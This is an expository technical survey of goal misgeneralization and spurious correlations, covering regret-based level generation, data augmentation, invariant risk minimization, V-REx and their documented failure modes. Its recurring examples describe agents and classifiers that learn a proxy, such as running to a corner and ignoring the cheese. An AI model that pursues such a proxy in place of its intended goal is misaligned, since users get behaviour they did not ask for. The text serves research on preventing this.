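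To approximate this objective, an "adversary" program keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary adds them to the store. Designers don't need to know which proxy the agent has learned, whereas with a built-in symmetry they have to choose the transformation in advance. But this method does require a level generator that can produce levels where the goal and the proxy differ, and a reward function that is correct in those levels.

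Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on three grid games, in which they varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared it with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels:

| Game | Most training levels | Separating levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
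| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The 2% of separating levels that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the first game, every version of regret-based training taught the agent to reach the cheese when only 1% of training levels separated the goal from the proxy, and some versions needed fewer. The best version, which also made small random edits to stored levels and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

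Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, and such programs rarely exist outside simple games. The more realistic versions treated the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level as the best achievable. This estimate failed in keys and chests, where the levels that separate goal from proxy have few chests. The agent seldom earned a high reward in them by chance, so its estimated regret was small. The adversary therefore chose these levels too rarely, and the version with random edits did worse than ordinary training.

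The other failures occurred because separating levels were scarce. Without edits, the adversary can only store levels that the generator produces, and in the main experiments the edits never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. Once the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the method prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training set contained no separating levels.

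### Generated backgrounds

Image-generating models can now give photo datasets some of the variety that a level generator would provide. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used Waterbirds, a benchmark where most training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They cut out each bird automatically and had a diffusion model paint four new backgrounds around it. They first trained a network to represent the same bird similarly against different backgrounds, then trained it to classify birds.

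Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. Much of this improvement may have come from the method's last stage, GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever group the network currently handles worst and needs labels for the backgrounds. GroupDRO alone scored 91.6%. The method scored 89.6% with the generated pictures but without the step that matched representations. On MetaShift, another benchmark, the full method scored 81.7% and GroupDRO alone scored 67.1%, which is better evidence that the new backgrounds helped.

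Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared generated edits with exact ones. Swapping Waterbirds backgrounds exactly gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%. Using a text-guided image editor instead gave 80.0%, not far above the study's 74.1% for ordinary training. The editor rarely damaged the bird but often failed to change the kind of background. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed it.

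An edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label is worse than no edit, because it trains the network to ignore the bird. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a watermark that usually appeared with one class. Randomizing the background alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. That accuracy fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edited pictures had the wrong kind of bird pasted in.

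### Carrying an invariance over to new cases

Augmentation would be much more useful if a network that saw some objects in every orientation learned to ignore orientation in general, because designers can't supply every transformation of every object. Perin and Deny tested whether networks learn this by rotating every image in a set of handwritten digits to eight angles. They trained networks on all the rotated images, except that one digit, such as 5, never appeared upright. The networks classified most new images well but did much worse on upright 5s. This held for a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data did not help.

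To explain this, they treated the networks as infinitely wide, in which case a prediction depends on how similar the new image is to each training image. An upright 5 resembles 5s tilted by 45 degrees, but it may also resemble other upright digits. The prediction does not take into account that every other digit keeps its label when rotated. The network therefore succeeds only if the classes are distinct enough and the training angles are close enough together. In the experiments, accuracy on the missing images did rise with the number of angles. By the same theory, an architecture with the right symmetry built in succeeds.

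Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found a similar problem when examples of some classes were merely scarce. They used images of handwritten Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. When they rotated test images again to measure invariance, the network's predicted probabilities changed more for classes with fewer training images.

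Showing the network the small classes more often narrowed the gap but did not close it, because it only repeated the same few rotations. The trend also remained when every class had the same number of original images and larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The variety of transformations seems to matter more than the number of distinct characters. Zhou and colleagues then trained a generative model to imitate the variation in the large classes and applied it to the small ones. This improved invariance to changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. They did not try it for rotation, because they knew of no model of this type that had learned to rotate images.

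These results come from classifiers, but agents could have the same problem. An agent that learns to collect coins wherever they are may not have learned that position is irrelevant for other rewarded objects. If those objects always appear in the same place during training, designers should vary their positions too.

### One shortcut in place of another

Removing one proxy can also make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of cars to measure this. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when these clues were misleading.

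| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| GroupDRO with labels for the background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation not designed to remove either clue, nearly tripled the loss from misleading backgrounds. GroupDRO dealt with the background but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation and combines the layers' predictions according to which kind of change an image seems to contain. It requires designers to know the types of shortcut in advance.

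The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many "carton" pictures in the ImageNet training set carry a Chinese watermark, and adding one to test pictures of cartons raised accuracy on them by 30 percentage points. After augmentation aimed at backgrounds or textures, the gain was 36 points. The six-point difference amounts to only three images, because ImageNet has 50 standard test images per class.

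Alavi uses a linear model to explain why this happens. Each feature adds to or subtracts from a score, and the answer is right if the score is positive. Suppose the bird itself counts for 2, the background for 3 and the watermark for 2.5. If the background is misleading but the watermark isn't, the score is 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the answer is right. Randomizing the watermark in training removes its weight, so it no longer offsets the background, and the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1, which makes the answer wrong. When both are misleading, the same change raises the score from −3.5 to −1. In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others.

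Real networks followed the same pattern on the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. GroupDRO's results on the car images also fit the pattern, since its accuracy drop when both clues were misleading shrank from 69.2 to 56.5 points. CutMix made performance worse in that case, but the theory does not apply to CutMix because it doesn't remove a particular shortcut.

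Alavi also trained networks on images with eight artificial shortcuts and randomized four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points on images where only some of the other four were misleading, so the network had not learned to ignore shortcuts in general. The number of shortcuts also made them hard to detect. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it, so a test that looked for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in confidence found all eight.

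## Invariant risk minimization: the method and its first results

Convolution and data augmentation enforce invariances that designers already know. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of the same name (IRM) to discover unknown invariances from data.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of a network that labels photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then mislabels a cow on a sandy beach.

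Ordinary training pools and shuffles all the photographs, which discards useful information about where each one came from. Suppose they come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Grass is strongly linked to cows in both countries, but more strongly in the second, while a cow's shape is equally good evidence in both. IRM treats each source of data as a separate training environment and looks for relations that stay the same across sources.

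### Causes and effects

The relation between a cause and the thing to be predicted is often the stable one. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from the other two. The best linear prediction that uses both is

Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

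If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training on the pooled data relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect, because it predicts Y more accurately than X₁ does. If a broken sensor later sets X₂ to a million, the prediction is useless. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is less accurate in both environments, but its weight on X₁ is 1 in both, and it still works when the sensor breaks.

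Minimizing the error in the worst environment doesn't solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors, and here minimizing any such average gives a model that relies on X₂. This approach worked for GroupDRO on the bird pictures because some of the groups had misleading backgrounds.

### The objective and its practical version

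Write R^e(f) for the risk, or average error, of a predictor f in environment e. IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The combination w∘Φ applies Φ first and then w. The objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w ∈ argmin_w̄ R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e

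The first line is ordinary training. The second requires w to be the best possible classifier for those features in each environment, where w̄ stands for any classifier that could take its place. If Φ passes on the colour of the landscape, the best classifier for one country gives "cow" a higher probability on grass than the best classifier for the other, so no single w is best in both. A single w can be best in both if Φ passes on only the animal's shape. A representation that passes on nothing may also satisfy the constraint, but it predicts badly, so the first line penalizes it.

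Solving this exactly is impractical, because checking the constraint for any Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction score, and w is a "dummy" multiplier on that score, fixed at 1. The gradient ∇ measures how the error in an environment would change if w moved slightly from 1. If scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the error, w = 1 is not the best choice in that environment, and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

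A fixed w can replace the search for the best one because rescaling the features can offset a change in w. For example, doubling the features and halving w leaves every prediction the same. Designers can therefore pick a w in advance and look for a Φ for which that w is best in every environment. Fixing w also prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging w, which would leave the predictions unchanged. Because the usual error measures are convex in w, a slope of zero at w = 1 means that 1 is the best multiplier, so training doesn't need an inner search for w.

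Arjovsky and colleagues also considered penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. This penalty works poorly near the solution because, as Φ's dependence on the spurious feature shrinks, the best classifier gives the feature more weight to compensate. The penalty therefore stays large until the dependence is exactly zero, then suddenly drops.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that a single multiplier is enough to test invariance for linear predictors. A neural network could pass the test and still not be invariant, because the test covers only rescaling. The paper also proves, for a linear setting, that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. The number required grows with the number of input variables, and the paper has no such proof for nonlinear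 models. Later papers, including *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), questioned whether the method achieves the intended invariance.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 another, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Two simple rules would then score as follows:

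| Rule | Training, 90% agreement | Training, 80% agreement | Test, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the two training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data and shape only 75%, so a model trained in the ordinary way should learn to use colour. This depends on the random label flips, because without them shape would be correct 100% of the time.

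The IRMv1 penalty can be computed by hand for a network that uses only colour and gives a probability of 85% to the label that the colour indicates. Its score is h = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, the gradient in an environment where colour agrees with the label at a rate a is h·(0.85 − a). The gradient is −0.087 where the rate is 90%, because the network's probability is too low there, and +0.087 where the rate is 80%, because the probability is too high. The penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.015. A network that uses only shape and gives a probability of 75% has a gradient of zero in both environments.

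The colour network has the lower total error, 0.85 against 1.12, so the shape network has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 19. The best colour rule assigns the same labels in both environments and differs only in how confident it should be. The penalty depends entirely on that difference in confidence.

Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
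|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The first network scored above 85% in training, more than any general rule based on colour and shape could, so it presumably also memorized some of the flipped labels. The IRM network's accuracy fell about four points from training to test, which suggests it still used colour a little. Removing the colour worked better than IRM, so a designer who already knows that colour is irrelevant should remove it.

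### Penalizing differences in error

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, known as V-REx. It adds the variance of the risks across the m training environments to their sum:

minimize: β · Var(R_1, …, R_m) + Σ_e R_e

where β sets the weight of the penalty. For the colour network above, the cross-entropy is 0.34 in one training environment and 0.51 in the other. For the shape network it is 0.56 in both. The variance is 0.0075 for colour and zero for shape, so V-REx prefers shape once β is above about 37, although shape does worse in both training environments.

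"Extrapolation" refers to environments beyond the training range. The colour rule makes 10% errors when colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and 20% errors when it agrees 80% of the time. Its error is linear in the agreement rate, so it makes 90% errors when the rate is 10%. If a rule has the same error at the first two rates, its line is flat and its error is the same at the third.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment and IRM scored 66.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. The same paper reports that some of the results for this task came from tuning on the test set, so they may overstate what designers could achieve without test data. The paper also tested versions of the task where the training environments contained different mixtures of digits or shades. When the mixtures differed strongly, IRM never beat guessing in a search over 340 combinations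 of settings. V-REx did better but was still fragile, beating guessing in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version.

V-REx has trouble when some environments are noisier than others. If a measuring instrument is less precise in one hospital, even the correct prediction rule has larger errors there. V-REx penalizes that difference and may produce a rule that predicts worse in the other hospital to even out the errors. IRM can accept the correct rule because the best prediction is the same in both hospitals.

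Krueger's (2021) doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, includes the work on risk extrapolation and connects it to the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend. Krueger argues that high benchmark scores often show that a system is capable but not that it is aligned, because networks tend to solve tasks using features very different from the ones people notice.

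### Whether more data would be enough

A simpler plan is to collect more varied data and train as usual. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that the result then depends on how much data comes from each environment. Suppose a share s of the Colored MNIST training data comes from the environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and the rest is split evenly between the original two. Colour then agrees with the label in a fraction 0.85 − 0.75s of the pooled data. Colour predicts the label better than shape does until s reaches 13%. It stops affecting the network's confidence only when s is about 47%, where colour and label agree half the time. With a larger share, the network learns to associate each colour with the opposite label. Collecting more images in the same proportions does not change these thresholds.

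The problem is general. Suppose that an unobserved cause Z affects how an input X is related to an outcome Y. Ordinary training learns

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X)

which depends on how common each value of Z was in the training data. Imagine a model that predicts whether a driver will brake and can see the brake light on the dashboard but not the road. In city traffic, a driver who braked a moment ago is still braking 95% of the time, and on motorways 60% of the time. If 80% of the moments with the light on come from cities, the model learns a probability of 88%, which is wrong in both places. Adding motorway recordings changes the number but can't make it right for both. The model would need a view of the road, or a label that gives the type of road.

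This error is called causal confusion because the model mistakes a correlation for a cause. It can do more damage when a model trained to predict starts to act. In the recordings, the brake light was evidence of an obstacle. Once the model drives the car, the light shows only whether the model itself has just braked, so a model that brakes whenever the light is on may never stop braking.

One reply is that scale will remove these errors through compression. The better a model predicts its data, the more compactly it can represent that data. As models improve, fewer strategies can match their performance, and those based on shallow correlations should drop out, leaving the true causal structure. Large datasets also contain clues to hidden causes. Speed or engine noise might indicate a motorway, and a model that can infer the type of road doesn't have to average over both types.

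This reply fails for Colored MNIST. Nothing in an image reveals which environment it came from, and colour improves prediction, so the best compression of the pooled data uses colour. The reply is much stronger when the input fully determines the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ordinary training on data from enough environments could find a predictor that makes no errors in any environment, if one exists. CoinRun is closer to this case, because the coin is usually visible when the agent needs to decide whether to go for it. That may be why a few levels with randomly placed coins helped so much.

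Recent evidence on scale also comes from games. Yue, Salia and colleagues studied behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human actions, in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). They began with a toy version of the braking problem. The input showed whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. Obstacles lasted for several steps, so the light predicted braking well, but the correct rule was to brake only for an obstacle. Networks with more layers learned this rule faster. A network with no nonlinear layers made no progress, although it could represent the rule.

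Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing 3D games. Such a model can predict the next action well just by repeating the last one. To test whether the models used the screen instead, they replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed more for bigger models and bigger datasets, except with the smallest dataset.

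This supports the reply for cases where the cause is visible. In the toy problem, the obstacle is always in the input and fully determines the action, so the argument about hidden causes doesn't apply. The score for the large models measures only how much they rely on the screen, so an agent that looked at the end wall and ignored the coin could score as well as one that looked at the coin.

### Environments for an agent's goal

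IRM uses "environment" to mean a source of data, whereas in reinforcement learning the word usually means the world an agent acts in. For CoinRun, one source might have the coin at the end wall in 90% of levels and another in 80%. The original training levels could not provide such sources, because the coin is at the end wall in all of them. Designers therefore still need some levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and they need to know which source each level came from, but they don't have to know what the proxy is.

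Even with suitable sources, invariance affects the two parts of an agent differently. If an agent gets the coin only when it is at the end wall, a critic that values reaching the wall should predict 9 points in the first source and 8 in the second, while a critic that values reaching the coin should predict 10 in both. The IRM constraint can distinguish between these estimates.

The constraint has much less effect on the actor. If the representation leaves out the coin, running to the end may well be the best policy in both sources, so that policy satisfies the constraint. Its only disadvantage is the reward it loses when the coin is elsewhere, which ordinary training already accounts for.

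Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, developed a version of IRM for policies:

maximize over Φ and π: Σ_d R^d(π∘Φ)

subject to: π ∈ argmax_π̄ R^d(π̄∘Φ) for every training domain d

Here d corresponds to e, and R^d is the reward the agent earns in domain d. The domains may differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. To approximate the constraint, Sonar and colleagues adapted a method from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Each domain gets its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates the policies in turn, each to improve the average policy's performance in its own domain.

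In one test, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys, then had to use grey ones. Invariant risk minimization and ordinary training both averaged a reward of 0.94 with the red and green keys. With grey keys, the invariant method averaged 0.85 and ordinary training 0.80, but ordinary training varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.12) that the difference is only weak evidence that the invariant method generalizes better.

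A second test used a simulated robot that learned to open doors with low hinge friction and then faced much stiffer ones. At the highest friction, the success rates were 81.0% and 78.2%, again with large variation between runs. The behaviour differed more clearly. With the invariant method, the robot learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs, while with ordinary training it learned in three of five to push with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors. Invariance may therefore have changed the robot's strategy, but its goal was clearly to open the door in either case. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also reports that V-REx earned more reward than IRM or ordinary training on two simulated control tasks with added spurious features.

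Imitation learning has no reward to correct a wrong goal, so invariance could matter more there. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) assume that an expert's actions depend on a hidden state that works the same way in every environment, while everything else in the observations is noise specific to each environment. Their method learns a representation of the hidden state, trains a classifier to predict the environment from it, and adjusts the representation until the classifier can't. The policy takes only this representation as input.

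They tested the method on hospital records by predicting when doctors put patients on a ventilator. They added artificial variables that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% at test. Their method predicted 85.5% of the decisions correctly, compared with 78.3% for behaviour cloning. Adding the IRMv1 penalty raised behaviour cloning's accuracy only to 79.1% and lowered the accuracy of three other imitation methods. In simulated control tasks and games, the penalty generally did not help and made training less stable.

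The method that did work gives the learned state the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the state have the same relation to the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching distributions can remove real causes. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients than another, severity of illness helps to identify the hospital, so the method would tend to remove severity from the state, even though the decision to use a ventilator should depend on it.

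## Why invariant risk minimization often fails

The IRM penalty helped on Colored MNIST but did little in the imitation-learning tests. Colored MNIST is unusually easy because colour is its only spurious feature. The method can fail in several ways with more spurious features, more flexible networks or less data, and researchers have worked out most of these failures exactly.

### More spurious features than environments

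*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* studies the method in a simple model of the data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, some invariant features z_c and d spurious features z_s. In environment e,

z_c = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²

z_s = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The invariant features have the same average, μ_c, in every environment, while the average of the other features, μ_e, differs between environments. The network's input is a mixture of both kinds of features. It trains on unlimited data from each of E environments, so small samples can't explain any failure.

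If the mixture and the network's representation are both linear, the outcome depends on whether E is larger than d:

- If E > d, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ d and no environment's μ_e is a combination of the others, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor, so the IRM objective prefers it.

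The second result holds because spurious features that vary between environments can combine into a feature that doesn't vary. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, and both grass and fences suggest a cow. The table gives each feature's average for cows. The average for camels is the negative of that value, and each feature has noise with variance 1.

| Country | Grass | Fences | Grass + fences |
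|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best classifier gives a weight of 2m/v to a feature with average m and noise variance v. The sum of grass and fences has an average of 2 and a noise variance of 2 in both A and B, so its best weight is 2 in both. If those are the only training environments, the sum satisfies the IRM constraint even though neither grass nor fences does alone.

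Suppose the animal's shape averages 1 with a noise variance of 1 in every country. Shape alone then gives 84% accuracy, the sum of grass and fences alone gives 92%, and shape and the sum together give 96%. IRM minimizes error among the representations that satisfy its constraint, so it uses both. In a new country where grass and fences average −1.5 and −0.5 for cows, this predictor is right only 28% of the time, while shape alone is still right 84% of the time.

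Adding country C solves the problem, because the best weight for the sum is 1 there and no other weighting of grass and fences has the same strength in all three countries. Three environments are enough for two spurious features, but a photograph may contain hundreds of features that happen to predict its label, and designers rarely have hundreds of suitable data sources. This result is less demanding than the original IRM theorem, because the number of environments needed depends only on the number of spurious features and not on the number of input variables, but it also proves that fewer environments are not enough.

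### Invariance only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, invariant risk minimization can fail even when E > d. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this by constructing a network that behaves invariantly only on nearly all its training data. For each training environment, the construction places one ball around the average spurious features and another around their mirror image, for the other label. The balls are wide enough to hold almost all of that environment's examples. The representation passes on only the invariant features inside the balls but all features outside them, where the classifier uses the spurious features just as ordinary training would.

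With a noise variance of 1, and for any ε > 1 and δ > 0, the theorem states that:

- The network matches the best invariant predictor on all but a share p = exp(−d·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) of the training data.
- Its IRMv1 penalty is at most proportional to p², apart from factors that depend on ε, d and the size of the averages.
- If the average of a test environment lies at least (√ε + δ)·√d from every training average and its mirror image, the network matches ordinary training on all but a share q = (2E/(√π·δ))·exp(−δ²) of the test examples.

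With 1,000 spurious features, five environments, ε = 1.5 and δ = 3, the share p is about 3 in 100 trillion, so no realistic training set would contain an example that reveals the network's reliance on spurious features. The test environment has to lie about 4.2 times as far from the training averages as a typical training example does. In such an environment, the network relies on spurious features for at least 99.97% of inputs. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets more than 97% of its answers wrong.

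The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the network can in effect memorize where each one lies. Real networks still show a milder version of the problem. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many methods produced representations invariant across the training environments but not across new ones.

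Designers could prevent this failure by collecting environments that cover every situation the model will encounter, but then ordinary training, or training on the worst environment, should do about as well as IRM. The same theorems apply to V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

### A predictor that passes the test without being invariant

The failures described so far would occur even if designers could solve IRM exactly. IRMv1, the practical version, has a further weakness because its penalty measures only the effect of rescaling the scores. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows how this can cause failure in a simplified Colored MNIST where the input is two bits, one for shape and one for colour.

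The label is +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. The predictor outputs a number, and its error is half the squared difference between that number and the label, so the ideal output is the average label for the given input. All three predictors below take their sign from the shape, so they predict the same labels and differ only in confidence.

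| Predictor | Size of output, shape and colour agree | Size of output, they disagree | Error, colour 80% | Error, colour 75% | Error, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM does not use colour, as intended, but IRMv1 relies on it even more than ordinary training does and has the highest test error of the three.

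IRMv1 accepts this predictor even though its outputs differ from the ideal ones, which are the average labels in each environment. In the first environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits point to +1 and 0.385 when only shape does. In the second, the averages are 0.929 and 0.5. The predictor outputs 0.956 and 0.294, so in both environments its outputs are too far from zero when the bits agree and too close to zero when they disagree. Scaling up all the outputs would reduce the second error but worsen the first. At these exact values the two effects cancel in both environments, so the gradient with respect to scale is zero and so is the penalty.

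More training environments may not help. IRMv1 would still produce the same predictor if the researchers added any number of environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time. Increasing λ in this setting moves the solution further from that of ordinary training and makes it rely more on colour.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the constraint. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

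E_e[f(x)²] = E_e[f(x)·y] in every environment e

where E_e is the average over environment e. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the equation can hold in each without making the environments agree on anything. For the bad predictor above, both sides are about 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second. Huh and Baidya instead require E_e[f(x)·y] to be the same in all environments. This rejects the bad predictor and accepts the one that uses only shape, which has a value of 0.64 in both. Their method did much better than IRMv1 in their image experiments, but its guarantee for linear problems still requires more environments than spurious features.

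With real neural networks, IRMv1 failed less severely than the two-bit calculation predicts. On a Colored MNIST task with the same agreement rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally badly at test time. IRMv1 fell further behind when the network processed shape and colour separately, which makes the setup more like the two-bit case.

Even exact IRM can select a worse predictor when a task has more than one invariant feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two predictors that satisfy the constraint in every possible environment. One has an error of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, although its error can reach 0.50 in other environments.

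### Small errors in the data

These examples use exact probabilities, but a real dataset only approximates them, and exact IRM is very sensitive to the difference. Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each of three environments, while colour agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. IRM then finds the shape predictor. But in samples of about 7,500 examples per environment, shape might agree 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, since chance deviations of half a percentage point are normal at that size.

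The best output for shape is now 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. No single value is optimal in all three, so the shape predictor violates the constraint. When the researchers slightly changed the agreement rates for both shape and colour in this way, the only solution left was to output zero for every image.

A moderate λ avoids this by allowing small violations. But if λ is too small, the model uses colour, and if it is too large for the amount of data, the model learns nothing. There was no principled way to choose λ when the paper appeared in 2021, and choosing it by accuracy in the training environments tends to favour models that use colour.

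### Enough data, but too much computation

Even with varied environments, plenty of data and an objective without these flaws, designers may be unable to find the invariant features in a reasonable time. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems where exactly one combination of the inputs predicts the label and does so equally well in every environment. Checking every candidate would find it with a moderate amount of data, but the number of candidates grows exponentially. Any fast method for finding it would also solve another problem that they assume is hard.

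That problem is to find a hidden signal involving only a few of many variables. The assumption resembles a standard one about finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive it from the planted clique assumption. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean typical datasets are this hard.

In small simulations with 4 invariant features among 20, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It had only 4,845 sets of features to check, but choosing 10 features from 100 would give about 17 trillion.

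Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much data the task needs when computation is unlimited. In a linear model with k invariant dimensions out of D, the number of examples required from each environment is proportional to

k(D − k) / (E·γ²)

where γ measures how much the spurious correlations differ between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling the differences between them divides it by four. The formula assumes that the differences cover every spurious direction, which in general again takes more environments than spurious dimensions. In the simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method identified from 20% to 100%. A few very different data sources can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

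### DomainBed and the hospital study

While theorists were finding these problems, others tested IRM on realistic data. The most influential test came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four researchers who had proposed IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under the same conditions, which covered nine methods and seven image datasets. One dataset contained photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and each model was trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

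For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and λ. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing the best settings, because earlier papers had often left this step unexplained or might have used test data for it. The table gives accuracy in the test environment.

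| Data for choosing the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Average of seven datasets, ERM | Average of seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

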